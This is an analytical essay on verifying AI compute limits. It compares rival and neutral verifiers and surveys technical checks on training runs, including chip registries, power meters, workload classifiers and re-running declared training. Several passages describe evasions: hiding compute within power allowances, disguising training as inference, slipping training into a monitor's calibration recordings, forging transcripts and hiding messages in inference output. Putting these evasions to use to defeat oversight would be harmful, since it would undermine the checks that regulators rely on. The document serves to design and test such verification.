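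The audience must know roughly how biased each verifier is. If the regulator wrongly believes that the auditor is neutral and catches 95 per cent of breaches, it will take a clean report to mean that the chance of a breach is about 1 per cent, when the true figure is 7 per cent. A rival's bias is at least obvious, so the audience can allow for it, but an auditor's dependence on the host may be hidden in a contract.

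The percentages also depend on how common breaches are. If only 2 per cent of hosts break the limit, the chance that an accused host has broken it is about 22 per cent when the auditor makes the accusation and 6 per cent when the rival does. A regulator who punished hosts on the basis of one report from either would then mostly punish innocent ones.

### Deterring a breach

Verification can also prevent breaches, if hosts expect it to have consequences. A host that weighs costs against benefits will keep to the limit if

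chance of detection × chance that the audience believes the report × penalty > gain from the breach.

Because the three terms on the left are multiplied, their product is small if any one of them is very small. Even excellent inspectors deter nobody if their audience dismisses their findings, or believes them but does nothing.

The condition helps to explain why a rival can catch more and deter less. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator acts on 80 per cent of the auditor's accusations and 45 per cent of the rival's, roughly in line with how often they are true. A guilty host then faces a 56 per cent chance of punishment with the auditor (0.70 × 0.80) and about 43 per cent with the rival (0.95 × 0.45). To deter the host, the penalty must be at least 1.8 times the gain with the auditor and 2.3 times the gain with the rival.

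The simple condition leaves out false accusations, which weaken deterrence further because a host that expects to be accused anyway has less reason to comply. If the regulator cannot tell true accusations from false ones, an honest host faces a 4 per cent chance of punishment under the auditor and 13.5 per cent under the rival. A breach raises that chance by 52 percentage points with the auditor but only 29 with the rival. To deter a breach, the penalty now has to be 1.9 times the gain with the auditor and 3.4 times with the rival.

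The rival can make its accusations more credible by showing its evidence. If seeing this evidence led the regulator to act on 90 per cent of the rival's true accusations and 10 per cent of its false ones, a breach would add more than 82 points to the host's risk. A penalty of 1.2 times the gain would then be enough to deter a breach, and the rival would be a better deterrent than the auditor. The United States gave up some of this advantage when it accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty but kept much of its evidence secret.

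The gain from a breach is hard to estimate for AI. A company that exceeds a compute limit might gain a few months of extra sales, which a large fine could offset, but a government that expects a lasting military advantage might accept any penalty that other countries could realistically impose. A penalty can also come too late, because it does not take the model away once the host has trained and copied it.

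### Advocates and neutral investigators

Courts have faced the choice between partisan and neutral fact-finders for centuries. In an adversarial system, each side gathers evidence for its own case and a judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial system, the judge directs the investigation. The results of economists' models of both systems depend heavily on whether the parties can lie.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties who can hide information but cannot forge it. A sophisticated decision-maker may not even need these parties to compete. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the regulator knows every host keeps unforgeable logs of its computing. A host that used 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations will show its logs, and so will one that used 9.9 × 10²⁵, because otherwise the regulator might group it with hosts above the limit. Only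 a host above the limit has a reason to refuse, so the regulator can treat a refusal as an admission.

This reasoning fails if the regulator does not know what there is to hide. It cannot infer anything from a missing log if it does not know that the data centre exists. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties does not generally make up for a decision-maker's lack of information or sophistication, but that it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival that knew about the data centre, for example, would want to report it.

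Vaccari (2023) points out that relying on interested parties in this way works only if they are well informed and the drawbacks of lying outweigh any gain. Some AI claims are much harder to fake than others. A host would find it hard to forge someone else's satellite image or a log signed by secure hardware. It could much more easily exaggerate how hard its testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and a rival could just as easily describe an ordinary test result as alarming. Opposed interests may therefore help more in disputes over hidden data centres than in those over what a test result means.

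When lying is possible but costly, the parties may also stay silent. In the model in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), the two sides never both testify. One side testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. A regulator in the arbiter's position would hear from the rival when the evidence was bad for the host, from the host when it was good, and from neither in ordinary cases.

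Finding evidence also takes work, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that partisans are easier to motivate to do it than a neutral investigator. In their model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe it in *Sequential Advocacy*, a decision-maker can make one of two opposite changes or leave things as they are. It cannot write a contract that pays for good evidence, because no court could verify the quality of the evidence, so it pays according to the decision that follows. A single investigator who finds evidence for one change then has little reason to look for evidence against it, because conflicting findings cancel out and leave her as badly off as if she had found nothing.

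A small calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose a regulator may tighten a developer's compute limit, loosen it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence on either side takes an investigator effort worth one unit of pay, and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The regulator pays her only if the limit changes. If she looks on one side, she has a 40 per cent chance of being paid. If she looks on both, she is paid when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search takes as much effort as the first but raises her chance of being paid by only eight percentage points, so the regulator must offer 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. On average she receives six units for work worth two.

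Suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each only if her side wins. Each has a 24 per cent chance of winning, which requires her to find evidence and her opponent to find none. A prize of about 4.2 units covers her effort, and the regulator spends two units on average instead of six. The regulator cannot motivate the single investigator to search twice if each search succeeds half the time or more, because a second search would then never improve her chance of payment.

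A rival may not need the prize. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that agents who already care about the outcome are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. A competitor that would gain customers if the host had to withdraw its model already has a reason to look for problems, and may pay for the search itself. Only the host would have a similar reason to make the case for the model at its own expense.

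Beniers and colleagues later let the advocates search over two periods instead of one. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and will stop looking unless the decision-maker also pays her when nothing changes. But an advocate can sometimes earn that payment without doing any work. Having the advocates search one after the other reduces this waste, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. But it also takes longer or results in less investigation, which would matter if a developer planned to release its model in a few weeks.

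Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes a stronger case for partisans. He shows that hearing from the two sides can beat an independent investigation even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well. In a dispute over computing, for example, the host has by far the best records of its own chips, so a regulator could require it to account for them and count a failure to do so against it. If a neutral investigator finds nothing, the regulator gets no similar clue, because the investigator had no special access to the answer.

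Other models are less favourable to interested parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that each party presents its single most favourable piece of evidence, whereas a neutral investigator reports the average of everything she finds. They conclude that neither system is always better. In a safety evaluation, a rival that ran a hundred tests would publish the most frightening result. That result could badly misrepresent how the model usually behaves, but it might be exactly what a regulator needs to know whether the model can ever help someone build a weapon. Kim models expert witnesses and finds that decisions are less accurate when litigants supply the witnesses than under a centralised institution, because the litigants' behaviour leaves the court more uncertain.

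Two opposed parties may also have less reason to investigate when both are looking into the same question. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, attribute this to what the decision-maker infers from silence. In the earlier example, the host has a 20 per cent chance of being in breach. Suppose a rival would find and reveal proof of a real breach 60 per cent of the time. If only the rival is looking, its silence reduces the chance of breach to about 9 per cent. If the host would also find and reveal proof of its innocence 60 per cent of the time, silence from both leaves the chance at 20 per cent, because the regulator cannot tell whose evidence is missing. Neither party then loses much by staying silent, so each has less reason to investigate. Lefebvre and Martimort also cite Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), who showed that adding experts can leave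 a decision-maker worse off for similar reasons.

The decision-maker may have its own motives too. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, study disputes in which the loser can appeal. They find that an opportunistic decision-maker misbehaves less when the parties supply the information than when an independent investigator does, because appeals are then a more efficient check on the decision-maker. A regulator that wanted to protect a national champion would find it harder to ignore a breach if a foreign rival held the proof.

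In these models, neither partisans nor neutrals are always the better verifiers. Partisans do best when the audience can check their evidence and both sides are able to find it. Many claims about AI don't meet the second condition, because nearly all the evidence is on the host's computers. The models therefore support rival verification most clearly for matters that a rival can investigate from outside.

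### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The models also don't show how much real auditors favour the companies that pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

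The rules contained several safeguards. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. This gap suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

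The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

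Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system and found that the ordinary audits understated pollution. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also put 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

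Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors choosing to join. Some false reporting continued. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39 per cent still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

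Under the old system, the back-checks found about 56 per cent of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, roughly one passing grade in three was false. On the same assumption, the figure under the new system was about one in twelve. A regulator could have learned far more from the same kind of report, in some cases from the same firm, if it knew that the factory had not chosen or paid the auditor.

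The more honest audits led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last visits, an independent survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

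The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the deterrence condition well. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants with readings over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants that exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties, while plants slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation and had little reason to spend money on getting under it.

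Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise their introduction. They think the changes work best in combination. A higher fee without back-checks could fund bigger kickbacks, and back-checks would do less if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of about $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

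### Arthur Andersen and Enron

An auditor that comes to serve the company it is supposed to check is often called captured. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen was also earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, and thousands of people lost their jobs or pensions.

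Andersen had a reason to overlook Enron's fraud even without a stake in it, if it wanted to keep Enron as a client. One scandal cannot show how often auditors behave like this, but credit ratings offer a more systematic comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

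American reforms after Enron changed the supervision of auditors more than their dependence on clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private, non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, and investigates and fines auditors. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies still hired and paid their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently.

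### How much carries over to AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI evaluators miss breaches or make false accusations. The Gujarat researchers could measure such errors among pollution auditors because two teams can test the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect similar answers. A compute total might be almost as easy to re-measure if the host's records are sound. In a safety evaluation, however, a second team may find a dangerous ability that the first missed simply because the second team spent longer on elicitation. A back-check would then show that the results differed, but not whether the first evaluator was lenient, underfunded or unlucky. Accuracy bonuses would also be hard to design until evaluators agreed on what counted as the right answer.

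There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories in Gujarat. The researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and a new auditor could learn enough about a textile plant in a day or so. An evaluator may need much longer to understand a developer's systems, so frequent random reassignment could waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year might be better in such settings. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that, judging by American experience, this is not enough without regulation.

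Moving payment to a central pool would remove only some of an AI evaluator's reasons to please the host. Koivula and Tlaie, who propose such a pool for AI, point out that evaluators may own shares in the companies they assess or hope to work for them later. A host can also reward a friendly evaluator with better access to its next model. The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke and waste water under a legal mandate, so a particular factory's goodwill probably mattered less to them once the factory no longer controlled their pay.

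The factories' response depended on a regulator with unusually strong powers. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the sampled plants. More accurate AI evaluations would change developers' behaviour in the same way only if someone were able and willing to impose comparable penalties.

The experiment also tested only auditors and did not have competitors measure a factory's waste water. Its results support the idea that a dependent auditor misses breaches and that better incentives can reduce the problem, but they don't show how often a rival would make false accusations. The arms control record doesn't show this either, because inspectors found few serious breaches and governments kept much of their intelligence secret.

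Testing the verifiers themselves could provide some figures. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a developer or regulator could hide a known dangerous behaviour in some models and give these, along with unaltered models, to auditors and rivals without saying which were which. The results would show how often each verifier detected the planted behaviour and how often it falsely reported that behaviour in unaltered models. The test would probably overstate rivals' reliability, because they have little to gain from falsely accusing a test model and would behave better than they might with a competitor's actual product.

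## How can a training run be checked from outside?

What a rival can find out on its own depends on the traces a training run leaves outside the host's computers. The chips are the best place to start, because few factories can make them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen that could produce chips suited to efficient training. He proposed that a group of governments watch these factories and keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. Responsibility for a chip would pass from the factory to the companies that cut and package it, and then to the buyer. If a chip went missing, its last holder would have to explain where it went.

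Older chips are harder to trace. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that millions of relevant chips already existed. They knew of no central record of them, but thought governments could set up a registry within a year. A chip that drops out of the registry is hard to find again, because from a distance it looks like any other computer equipment. Chips could in principle report their location by timing messages to servers in known places. But a host that extracted a chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place, and Scher and Thiergart expected a secure version to take at least two years.

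A rival could rely on the registry only if it trusted whoever monitored the chip factories. That trust is easiest when the host imports its chips, since the rival or its allies may have made them. A country that makes its own chips would have to let foreign observers into its factories. Its rivals would still need to look for undeclared factories, perhaps by tracking sales of the machines that print circuits onto chips.

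### Searching for undeclared data centres

In the running example, the host trained its model on 25,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the chips together draw 35 megawatts and give off heat that infrared satellites may detect. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could also use electricity data to roughly estimate the computing done.

But the host could pump the heat into a large body of water, or divide the chips among ten sites that draw 3.5 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, few of which are likely to contain AI chips. They think searching for secret sites may work if the rules cover only very large ones, such as those with more than 50,000 chips, but the host in this example has half that many.

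A rival searching this way will usually find a building with an unexplained power supply. That is a good reason to request an inspection, but the rival learns little from it about what the chips inside are doing.

### Inspecting the chips

In the simplest inspection, inspectors count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry, and leave cameras behind to show whether anyone moves them between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this almost immediately if hosts let inspectors in.

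Shavit also wanted the chips to carry evidence of their past work. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip and record a hash of the model weights held in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. An inspector could later check whether the recorded hashes matched the host's declared training runs. The inspector would also look for physical damage, because a host with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its software protections, but not easily without leaving marks. A host that did not want inspectors in its building could remove the storage drives and send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

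The inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If each inspected chip has a chance *q* of carrying evidence, the number of inspections needed to succeed with probability *p* is

*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*).

Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy about 4,030 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the host owns 100,000 such chips, about 4 per cent of them would be used. Each chip records its weights every ten days on average, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of doing so in a given month. This makes *q* about 3.8 per cent, and about 60 inspections over the year give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would use so few of the chips that it would take 24,300 inspections to have the same chance of catching it.

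Weights recorded before a run passes the limit don't prove a breach, because the host could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach twice the limit, although a verifier can compensate by planning its inspections around half the real limit. Hosts might also pool their chips so that each contributes only a few to a joint run, and the verifier would then have to sample all the chips as if they had a single owner. For a world with ten million fast chips and runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

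Many chips already in data centres lack the security features for this kind of logging. Some would also need exemptions, since the same chips run climate models and other work unrelated to AI. Without the logs, inspectors can only count chips and estimate what those chips could have computed.

### Counting the operations

The estimate itself is a simple multiplication:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

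Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. The example host's chips each manage 4 × 10¹⁴, which is 40 per cent utilisation, so its total over 100 days is

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁵.

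If the chips had really run at 50 per cent utilisation, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶, above the limit. Inspectors can count chips and days, but they have to get utilisation from the host's records or from an estimate of what good engineers could achieve. Baker and colleagues describe making such estimates as an unsolved research problem.

The host also has to explain what its chips did for the rest of the year. Sixteen more days of training would take the announced model past 10²⁶ operations, so the host must account for all but about two weeks of the other 265 days. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The host keeps a register of everything its chips did, the verifier checks it, and they work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a violation.

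Every operation uses energy, so an outside power meter offers some check on a training run, but it can miss hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much it could miss in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy needed for an operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. Suppose, with invented figures, that declared work could legitimately use anything from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation. If the host runs it at 1.0, it can spend up to 0.4 units per declared operation on hidden work. If a hidden operation takes 0.8 units, the host can hide one for every two it declares.

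Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, but it may run in a faster number format. Nvidia's older A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. If declared 16-bit work takes up half the machine's time, the machine could do as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could do 16-bit operations in the full time.

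Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements on A100s that a meter alone might miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This bound is deliberately cautious because it assumes every condition can favour the host at once. One schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 times capacity when the host faced several further restrictions and the verifier could re-run the declared work.

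At full speed, the example host's cluster could perform 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the A100 figures applied to this cluster, which nobody has shown, 41% of capacity would be 8.9 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a hidden second run as large as the declared one. At 5.9% of capacity, the host could hide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing its total, including the declared run, to 9.9 × 10²⁵, just within the limit. So a meter is useful mainly in combination with other checks. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot establish.

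### Telling training from inference

To enforce a rule that limits only training, a verifier must be able to distinguish training from inference. In a training step, the chips run data through the model, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and update the weights. In inference, they only run data through the model, so the two activities draw power in different patterns.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other computing. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested a classifier on each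 disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with small updates to a few added weights, and the classifier detected only 48 to 88 per cent of those cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

Hosts can also read power use and other measurements from counters on the chip, without a probe. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) achieved an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent with such readings across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest. A rival would have little reason to trust these counters anyway, because the host's software reads them and could replay a recording of innocent work. The rival could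 place more trust in its own probe.

Both studies needed examples of forbidden work, so a host might evade detection by inventing a disguise that nobody had recorded. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried recording only the permitted work and treating anything different as suspicious. On one H200, his monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 25,000 chips would produce about 68,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before accusing anyone.

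The recordings of permitted work are a weak point. When Kimpson left the idle state out of them, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. But when he slipped 18 five-second pieces of training, 90 seconds in total, into the 340 recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. Testing the monitor on openly labelled training did not expose the problem, because it still detected that training. A verifier who distrusts the host would therefore need to supervise the recordings closely, and a rival seems more likely to insist on this than an auditor who wants to stay on good terms with the client.

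Putting a probe on every chip would be intrusive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered using a single power meter for a whole data centre. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In their simulations, a program that followed this rhythm detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated it. This hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale training experiments, producing an equally good model with this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing. Nobody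 has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

Network traffic can also help show whether a large training run is under way, and limiting it could perhaps prevent such runs altogether. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, say 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text output needs little bandwidth, while training across groups involves exchanging large sets of proposed changes to the weights. If a group's outside connection could carry only its text output, say 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, sending one full set of changes for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take about 58 days. Developers can compress the changes or exchange them less often, so the limit would need revising as training methods improved. A rival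 could check the cables without seeing the data they carry, which makes the idea attractive for verification between governments.

All of these methods depend on training remaining distinct from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become unreliable as inference and fine-tuning add more to what models can do. A host could then use permitted hours to develop the capability the rule was meant to restrict, even if the classifier labelled every hour correctly.

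### Re-running parts of a declared run

The verifier can repeat part of the computation to find out what a host trained and on which data. Shavit adapted this idea from "proof of learning", which other researchers proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owned a model.

1. During training, the host regularly saves a checkpoint. It also keeps the training data in the order of use, together with the code and settings. It gives the verifier hashes of all these files, which together form the transcript.
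2. The verifier checks that the starting weights came from an agreed random-number generator. Otherwise the host could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last had ended.
3. The verifier picks random segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The host did not know which segments it would pick when it handed over the hashes.
4. The host brings the files for those segments to a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides consider secure and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, then trains from the earlier checkpoint on the listed data.
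5. The cluster compares the resulting weights with the host's later checkpoint and reports whether they are close enough.

Suppose a host used forbidden data in 5 per cent of the segments and listed harmless data instead. Each random choice misses the misreported segments with probability 0.95, so 60 choices find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent of the segments are misreported, the chance drops to 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take about 600 choices.

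Even half a per cent of a run can matter, since in the example it is 4.3 × 10²³ operations, more than all of GPT-3's training. If the host divided its run into 10,000 segments, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 15 days to repeat 60 of them and 150 days to repeat 600. A verifier could use more chips, but both sides would have to trust every one.

Random sampling is also a poor way to catch a host that understates how much training it did. Suppose a host leaves 20 days of training between two checkpoints out of the transcript. Only one of 10,000 segments would be false, and checking 60 at random would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore also measure how far the weights moved in every segment, which takes much less computing than retraining, and rerun the segments with unusually large changes. The verifier could detect training after the transcript's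 last checkpoint only by comparing that checkpoint with the released model.

A host might also forge the transcript. Researchers have found ways to fool early versions of proof of learning. Shavit's problem is harder because the host knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. He left a provably secure method to future work, but suggested that verifiers could meanwhile keep some tests secret so that a host could never be sure a forgery would pass.

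Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed some tests of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One relies on models fitting examples unusually well just after seeing them. If the transcript lists a batch of text just before a checkpoint, the model saved there should do noticeably better on that text than on similar text it has not seen recently. They also had the host commit to the random seed before training, which leaves less room to adjust the history afterwards. Their tests caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning. In principle, a verifier who suspected a host of training on a competitor's outputs could test for those outputs in the same way.

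### Rounding errors

Even an honest re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of addition on AI chips depends on the hardware, the software version and how much work the chips are processing together.

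These differences build up during training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that longer re-run segments ended further from the original weights. Shorter segments reduce the differences but require the host to compute hashes more often, which slows training. The verifier must also decide how large a difference to accept, and any allowance gives a dishonest host some room to cheat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, points out that during inference a host could use this allowance to hide messages in the output or to process undeclared requests alongside declared ones.

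Exact repetition would avoid the problem. Cankaya shows that software can reproduce a model's inference exactly across several types of Nvidia chip if the host records enough about its set-up. For training, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work that fixes the order of operations, and other work that calculates with extra precision and logs how the machine rounded certain results. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, aim to let auditors reproduce a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, which could matter to a rival government that cannot buy the host's chips. If the results have to match exactly, the two sides have less to argue about, and it matters less whether a rival or a neutral auditor compares them.

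### Runs without a transcript

Re-running can confirm only what the host has declared. A host that trained a second model in secret can hand over a perfect transcript of the first, and the verifier will find nothing wrong with it. Shavit proposes starting from the chips. If a chip has recorded a hash of some weights and no transcript accounts for it, the missing transcript is evidence against the host. But this works only for chips that are in the registry and log accurately. For the others, the verifier still has to search for hidden sites and account for unexplained hours.

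Baker and colleagues accordingly describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check both declared and undeclared computing:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- taps on the network cables between chips, whose data the verifier could compare with the declared work
- outside sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running
- programmes for whistleblowers
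- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The chip features could provide the most precise information but are hard to trust, partly because the host or its allies may have designed the chips. Taps and sensors are separate devices that both sides could vet and add to existing data centres. The last three layers need little new technology and could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

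Financial rewards may encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues mention that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' funds. A government hiding a training run could cut staff off from outsiders, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with them.

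If the six layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and worked independently, together they would catch more than 98 per cent of violations (1 − 0.5⁶). But real layers would often fail together. For example, a secret site staffed by a few trusted people would have no taps, no outside sensors and probably no whistleblowers, so intelligence agencies would have to find it. Baker and colleagues also expect hosts to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make much more progress.

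Scher and Thiergart set a demanding standard for verification in their work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. They assume that the cheater is a government that physically controls the chips and may spend billions of dollars on AI, and potentially billions more on defeating verification. Such a government might use methods that no company would consider worth the money. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a violation many times more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long.

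The disguises in the 2026 studies add much less overhead than that. The slowest in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests cut training speed by 69 per cent, so a run would take a little over three times as long. The most demanding disguise used against the data-centre meter required up to 3.7 times as much computing. A wealthy government could afford either if it expected to escape notice, so the monitoring methods have to deter it mainly through the chance of detection.

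Most of the methods in the MIRI report were years from use when it appeared in 2024, but Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, count its chips and watch them by camera do not need chips that report their own location. In the near term, governments' willingness to admit inspectors therefore matters more than engineering. Relying on access also favours whichever verifier the host will admit, which may not have the strongest motive to find a breach.

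### Prototypes in 2026

Most of the published results come from single chips or simulations, but two small companies are now building more complete systems. One is Amodo, the hardware engineering firm that hosted the H200 in the power experiments. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo is testing re-runs on a rack of H200s with network taps. It has concentrated on inference, where each re-run is short.

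Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is adding equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s between them, to check claims about where the chips are, how the institute is using them, and which model they have loaded. The institute then acts as the attacker. It writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and tries to fake power readings, move data through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures too.

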